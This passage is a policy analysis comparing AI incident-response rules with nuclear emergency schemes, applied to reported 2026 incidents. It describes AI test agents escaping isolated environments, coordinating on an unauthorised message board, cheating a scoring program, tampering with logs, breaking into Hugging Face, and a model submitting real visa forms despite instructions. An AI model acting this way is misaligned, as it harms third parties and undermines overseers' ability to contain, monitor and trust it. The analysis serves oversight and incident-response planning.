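The most detailed federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released on 16 October by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. No outsider has to be affected. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the attacker has instructed it, so the agencies don't treat such manipulation as the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

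The federal definitions avoid the main weakness of California's SB 53, under which a developer usually has to wait for harm. Under the federal guidance, an agent that escapes its test environment has caused an incident even if it does nothing else, and the developer can recognise the escape from its own systems.

The guidance tells each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and doesn't define graded levels. It acknowledges that control incidents vary in severity, which may affect which practices apply, and lists "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore give the same event different scores, and an official who received both would have no common plan for responding to either.

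Even so, some of the practices come close to emergency action levels. The agencies want each organisation to write a policy that sets out its responses to defined scenarios, with systems that enforce the policy automatically. They also want it to run drills and to be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly if it detects an incident or near miss. After an incident, it should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume.

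Suppose a company decided to cut off at once any agent that contacted a computer outside an approved list. Staff would not need to know why the agent had done it or whether it had caused damage. This rule would fully qualify as an action trigger, and it could work in seconds. But it would apply only inside that company, and since the guidance is voluntary, the company could choose a looser condition or none.

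NIST is likely to return to the subject. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists updates to the agency's incident response guidelines among its future work. A common set of three or four levels, each with actions attached, would be more useful to responders than a common severity score.

California's November 2026 recommendations include emergency powers. An official who learns of a dangerous incident through reporting rules may have no authority to stop it, and emergency powers would provide that authority. Officials can use these powers quickly only if the state decides beforehand which conditions justify them. Otherwise, they have to argue about the threshold during the emergency.

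### An international framework with eight criteria

The fullest attempt to write such conditions for AI concerns cooperation between countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed a framework in April for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They started with 27 candidate criteria and reduced them to eight, which assessors apply in order:

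| Criterion | What assessors check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Whether an AI system helped to cause the incident | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Whether it meets one of a few conditions too dangerous to wait on | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Whether it is one of a group of related events | If so, assess the group together |
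| 5. Harm | What kind of harm it has done, and how severe on a five-level scale | Escalate if severe enough |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it needs coordination across borders | Can lead to escalation at a lower severity |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent harm could affect other countries | Can lead to escalation at a lower severity |
| 8. Near miss | Whether it exposed a poorly controlled risk that others share | If so, send an alert |

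An incident can have one of three outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, and an alert provides information or support. Otherwise the incident is discarded as an international matter, though a national authority may still have substantial work to do.

The immediate triggers most closely resemble a nuclear emergency scheme. They cover expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of weights from a model that could greatly help people do harm, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that responders can't wait for confirmed harm in these cases because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole chain of events.

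A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to find out what the thief does with it. Control room staff likewise declare an emergency without being able to see the fuel.

### Testing it on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten documented incidents. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available, to see when the outcome would change.

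| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of an Anthropic coding tool for espionage; mass production of sexualised images with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | The exposed Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
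| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Half of the incidents led to escalation, but the researchers chose varied and mostly prominent cases, so this share is a poor guide to how often the framework would lead to escalation in practice. The tests were more useful for finding faults in existing rules.

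One fault in AI rules is that they often require confirmed harm, as SB 53 mostly does. Another is that they assess incidents one at a time. A single fake image may be a matter for the police, but Grok's users were producing thousands an hour. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping smaller incidents that happen within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model or adversary.

Legal wording can also be hard to apply quickly. An engineer deciding whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" would probably need a lawyer, and perhaps a court. The researchers want regulators to choose measurable substitutes before an incident happens. Nuclear planners similarly translate a general aim, such as protecting the public, into a water level or a temperature.

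Psychological harm poses a different problem because there may be no event to report. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger for such harm would have to depend on a rate, for instance when it rises suddenly above its usual level. But there is no agreed usual level, and the companies hold most of the data.

Gomez and colleagues found that developers are almost the only people who can see most AI incidents early, and have the least institutional incentive to report them. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but it doesn't cover every case, because journalists and intelligence agencies detected the Russian influence campaign while AI developers' own systems showed no sign of it.

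The ricin case raises the question of whether assessors should check causes before the immediate triggers. Indian authorities disrupted the alleged plot, but the researchers discarded the case because nobody confirmed that the accused had used AI. In a faster-moving case, assessors might still be investigating AI's role when the danger was greatest. The researchers left out a criterion about intent partly because assessors can rarely determine it in time, but they often can't determine causes in time either.

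They make the check less strict by letting assessors record how confident they are. It would be safer to accept a suspected link as enough to pass the check whenever one of the immediate triggers might apply. Officials would then sometimes activate an AI response for an ordinary crime, but other countries might tolerate that if the first step were only a phone call.

### A severity rating inside a fast decision

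Under the harm criterion, assessors have to rate how serious an incident is to decide whether to respond, although the facts needed for the rating may not exist yet. Nuclear authorities keep the rating separate from the decision to respond.

Gomez and colleagues treat Level 4 incidents as serious enough to escalate. On MIT FutureTech's own five-level scale, Level 4 starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million in losses. If governments used those thresholds, an ongoing attack that had killed 90 people would not meet the harm criterion. Officials also rarely have an accurate loss figure during the first day of an incident.

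The rating is also open to dispute, as the conflicting levels for the Grok images showed. Officials who disliked the consequences of escalating could argue for Level 3.

Nuclear schemes use one measure of harm, the off-site radiation dose. Staff can rely on projected doses, but they usually don't need them because the state of the plant has already met another emergency action level (EAL). Most AI harms have no equivalent of a dose monitor.

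One strength of the framework is that a low severity rating does not end the assessment. The most dangerous cases should already have met an immediate trigger, and a fast-spreading incident can still be escalated under the spread criterion.

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into hospital computers. After two hours, it has reached three hospitals, and nobody knows whether any patient has died. The criminals have not stolen a model, and the agent is doing what they want, so no developer has lost control of it. The known harm is slight. If the hospitals are in three countries, assessors can escalate the incident because of its spread. If they are all in one country, the incident probably stays a national matter, which is reasonable if that country can deal with it.

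The design would work less well if a national government copied it. The criteria for spread and irreversibility both concern effects across borders, so the decision to act on a purely domestic attack would depend mainly on the severity rating. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals, for example, the government would be waiting for a death count while the agent attacked more of them.

A better national trigger would be something hospital staff can observe, such as an unauthorised program controlling the systems that deliver treatment. The plan could be to disconnect those systems and warn other hospitals. Authorities could still rate the severity afterwards, once they knew what had happened to the patients.

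### A 24-hour rule borrowed partly from nuclear power

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, the 2025 paper that proposed "national security cases", also recommends requiring AI companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens a claim in their case. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Afterwards, it could investigate the cause and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

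The paper justifies the deadline by comparing it with rules for other dangerous activities. Nuclear plants must notify the NRC of events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of an engineered organism, and airlines must report an accident immediately.

The proposed condition for reporting is easier to use than the OECD's definition of a hazard. In the paper's example, a company learns that its system will be used to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant. Under the OECD's wording, staff would have to decide whether the attack could plausibly lead to serious harm, perhaps without a water expert on call. Under the proposal, they would check whether the event contradicted a claim the company had already made about its system. This is like checking a gauge reading against an EAL table, although the paper does not specify how much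 evidence is needed to weaken a claim.

The proposal takes its timing from the NRC's event reports but has no equivalent of the emergency classes. A failed safeguard that harmed nobody and an attack on the electricity grid would both require the same notice within 24 hours. The notice would describe the event, its effects and what the company had done about it. Someone at the agency would then have to work out a response without a prepared plan.

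Two of the paper's examples of government containment show how slow a response can be without such a plan. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. The paper cites these evacuations as precedents for government action, but planners introduced emergency classes to prevent delays like these.

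The agency could fix this by specifying what should happen when evidence contradicts a company's claim. For example, a company that claimed its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid could agree in advance to restrict access to the model as soon as such evidence appeared, and the agency would then warn grid operators. Evidence against a less important claim might require only a report.

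The proposal covers only models that companies have released to the public. It would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face or the visa applications in 2026, because both happened during testing. The paper notes that companies could also write national security cases for models they use internally.

### Thresholds for models

AI companies also publish safety policies with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a company has said it will take further precautions. Thresholds classify models rather than events, so a model can cross one without anything having gone wrong, and a model far below all of them can still be involved in a fatal accident. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a facility's hazard category, which determines what safeguards the facility needs before it operates.

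One of these thresholds has nevertheless led to something close to an emergency declaration. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

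Nuclear staff reason the same way when they declare a general emergency because they expect the fuel to be uncovered. In both cases, waiting for proof could use up the time available for precautions. Anthropic's decision shows that an AI company can write a forward-looking condition into its rules and apply it to itself.

The differences are large, though. The forecast concerned months or years of research, not the next few hours, and no accident was under way. Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided that it had been met, whereas a US plant cannot set its first EALs alone. A capability threshold mainly commits the company to its own precautions, while an emergency class also triggers plans outside the plant.

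The incentives may also differ. A plant operator has reasons to delay a declaration, whereas an AI company preparing to sell shares may gain from telling investors it expects faster progress, even if the statement worries regulators. Outside reviewers would need to see the evidence for the forecast to judge whether a company had declared too early or too late.

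## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Two incidents in 2026 tested how well AI companies notice problems, warn others and judge severity. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department during testing. The break-in did real damage and the visa applications almost none, but both companies missed early signs that their controls had failed.

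### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment and, to measure the models' full ability, turned off some of the safeguards used in its released products. The agents reached the internet anyway and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an experimental model that the company never planned to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

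The timeline combines that report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, and in some cases reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the test and advised that stopping it was not required |
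| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | After an alert on 5 July, staff took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had detected earlier that week, and had already reported it to law enforcement |
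| 17 July | – | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23–25 July | – | OpenAI shut down the experimental model and its relatives |

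Hugging Face detected the attack first, with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts. When it published its disclosure, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model was behind it or whether the agents had reached customers' data. Even so, it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which was the closest equivalent to a protective action in the episode.

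OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and that activity had not contributed to the break-in. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the agents to the break-in if they had left its own systems alone.

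### Alerts without a planned response

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. They could explain the alert, which may have made the warning seem less urgent. Nuclear plant staff, by contrast, can't skip a required declaration just because they can explain the alarm.

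By 5 July the evidence was stronger, because the agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. Staff responded the same day, but the tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July the agents found another way out. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about without establishing that the agents could no longer escape. Under the IAEA's rule for forecasts, such a repair would not have counted until someone confirmed that it worked.

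The people who made these decisions also lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although an internal team had seen such messages in late May. According to the technical report, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

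If OpenAI had decided in advance to pause a test and immediately tell its security leaders whenever an isolated agent reached the internet, that rule would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Staff wouldn't have needed to foresee an attack on another company to follow it.

Such a rule may often disrupt testing when agents have probed the limits of a test without doing any harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A company could limit the disruption by pausing only the affected test at first, and stopping all related tests if agents gained control of a system outside it.

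### From "unprecedented" to "warning shot"

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described its findings as preliminary. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the results of their own investigation, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept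 it.

About 700 agents took part in the attack and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The effort was pointless even for the agents' own purpose, because they were trying to satisfy a check they had read about online, and OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include it.

These findings made the incident look more serious without greatly changing the estimate of what Hugging Face had lost. In July it was mainly evidence that models could hack into a well-defended company. By late August it was also evidence that hundreds of agents could cooperate in ways nobody had arranged, without the company running them noticing. Fukushima's rating rose because officials had a new estimate of the release, a physical quantity that others could check, whereas people changed their view of the break-in because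 they learned more about why it had happened and what similar agents might do.

The outside investigation had limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts part of METR's text. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore can't rely on an agent's transcript as they would on a reliable instrument reading.

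The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that on 25 September researchers at Parse, a start-up, published a technical reconstruction of the attack. OpenAI replied that their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. The entry also includes a New York Times report that top executives had ignored two employees who raised security concerns months before the incident. The entry gives no severity level.

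State governments also became involved. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions an official investigation by Alabama. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

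The lawsuit is compatible with California officials' view that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, because the threshold determines only whether a company must notify the state, not whether it was at fault. But a reporting threshold is a poor measure of severity, since the state considered this incident serious enough to sue over even though its reporting law did not cover it.

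### Twenty visa applications

A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that Anthropic's model submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 in August. The model used the public form on the department's website. The department did not process any of the applications, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes the applications as incomplete.

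The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, it went to the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic had explicitly told it not to submit the form, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026). Anthropic described the model as an unreleased research model that was not at the frontier.

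Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The report did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

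That judgement of the harm seems right. It is more worrying that the May application did not lead anyone to prevent the August ones. If Anthropic had noticed it within a few weeks, staff could have blocked the real website or stopped the test before the model submitted 19 more. The single harmless form was therefore a near miss worth investigating, even though nobody at the State Department would have had reason to treat it as an emergency.

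Officials objected mainly to the delay. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A spam filter had kept the false murder tip from July from reaching investigators in Philadelphia. The city's police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

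Anthropic responded by turning off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This was reasonable because the company could no longer assume that its monitoring would detect something worse, although it was a drastic step after 20 unprocessed forms and a tip in a spam folder.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The scan found no case as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The later discovery of the visa applications does not contradict this, since Anthropic ranks them well below those four. But a search that finds no other incidents this severe can still leave smaller failures undiscovered or unreported.

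### Trial gradings

The table applies published definitions and thresholds to the two incidents. Apart from the OECD's label for the break-in, the gradings are the author's own, and no authority has issued them.

| Test | Break-in at Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | AI incident (the OECD monitor's own label) | AI hazard at most |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Probably reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not reportable |
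| California, SB 53 | Probably not reportable, though arguable | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not reportable, though arguable | Not reportable |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Control incident | Control incident or control near miss |
| MIT scale, physical harm | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| MIT scale, financial loss | Level 2 or 3 | Level 1 |
| MIT scale, privacy | Level 1 on the published evidence | Level 1 |

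The OECD's label comes from its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Its AI-generated explanation counts the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is doubtful because the term usually refers to services such as electricity and water. Harm to Hugging Face's property would be a stronger basis for the same label. The choice of basis would matter more under the EU's definition of a serious incident, which covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face was able to rebuild the affected systems.

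Three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 don't fit the break-in because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth, deceiving the developer, might fit because Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test and did not show the increased risk of catastrophe that the law also requires.

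The visa applications are a clearer case. The model disobeyed an instruction, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that it deceived the company, and SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic also described the model as not at the frontier, which is another reason to doubt that the law would apply. If it had applied, the company might still have met the 15-day deadline, because the deadline runs from discovery and most of the delay came before that.

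The federal guidance covers both events better because it does not require harm to outsiders. OpenAI's agents clearly took significant actions that broke their operator's limits. Raters could disagree about whether submitting a visa form is "significant". If they decided it was not, they could still call the submission a near miss, provided it posed a foreseeable risk of something worse.

The financial rating for the break-in is a guess, because neither company has published its costs. Hugging Face rebuilt servers and hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models. The total was very probably above $10,000, where Level 2 starts, and could easily have been above $1 million, where Level 3 starts. The privacy rating could rise if either company reported that the agents had obtained many people's personal data.

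On the MIT scale, the visa applications get the lowest level for every kind of harm. A scale modelled on INES would also count the failed safeguards. The instruction and the practice copy did not prevent the submissions, and monitoring did not catch them in time. But INES caps the rating at a lower level when the worst possible outcome is mild, and incomplete visa forms could do little damage. Level 1 would be reasonable, or Level 2 if the same monitoring gap could have hidden more dangerous actions.

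The same approach would give a higher rating to the events at OpenAI before 8 July, when the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. They had repeatedly got out of a test environment meant to isolate them and had taken control of an internal service. Raters could have placed this at Level 3 if they judged that little protection remained. If the tests had then stopped for good, the MIT scale would probably have recorded only the cost of an outage.

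### Compared with the nuclear cases

In the break-in, as in a nuclear accident, people had to act before they knew how severe it was. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it or whether customers' data was safe, but it could already replace credentials and warn users. Officials near Fukushima likewise ordered people to leave before anyone knew the size of the release.

The visa applications are more like the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse. Nobody could respond to either problem before it was found, and by then the immediate danger had passed. The visa applications were far less dangerous, but a later rating could draw attention to the failed safeguards, as the Level 3 rating did for Davis-Besse.

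The likeness is weaker for indicators. Unlike a nuclear plant's emergency action levels (EALs), OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 5 July had no meaning agreed in advance. Staff had to decide whether an agent's escape was a minor test fault or the start of an emergency, and security teams at other companies might have decided differently.

Authorities also had no prepared instructions for the public, which they would have in a nuclear general emergency. Hugging Face had to decide what to tell its users, and OpenAI had to trace and contact the owners of the other accounts its agents had used. The public didn't need to do anything about the visa applications, and the State Department could have discarded them if it had known where they came from.

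The largest difference between nuclear and AI incidents is how much outsiders can see. Radiation spreads beyond a damaged reactor, so Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission could estimate the Fukushima release from environmental measurements. The State Department had all 20 applications, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it knew an AI model had sent them. The police in Philadelphia saw only spam. Anthropic had the transcripts that explained both events but did not find them for weeks or months.

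The break-in was partly an exception. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and recognised that AI agents were responsible, and outside researchers later reconstructed much of what the agents had done. But Hugging Face could not identify the developer from its own evidence, and found out only when OpenAI got in touch.

Outsiders also struggle to find out how many incidents there have been. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases of unauthorised access, which the company had found by reviewing its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only ones. In August, the company found a fourth case in transcripts that its search had missed. It had gone unnoticed since January.

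According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Those researchers would need the companies' transcripts, including those of tests that appeared to go well. They would also need a way to decide which incidents were most serious, but a severity rating for that purpose could wait until the facts were known.
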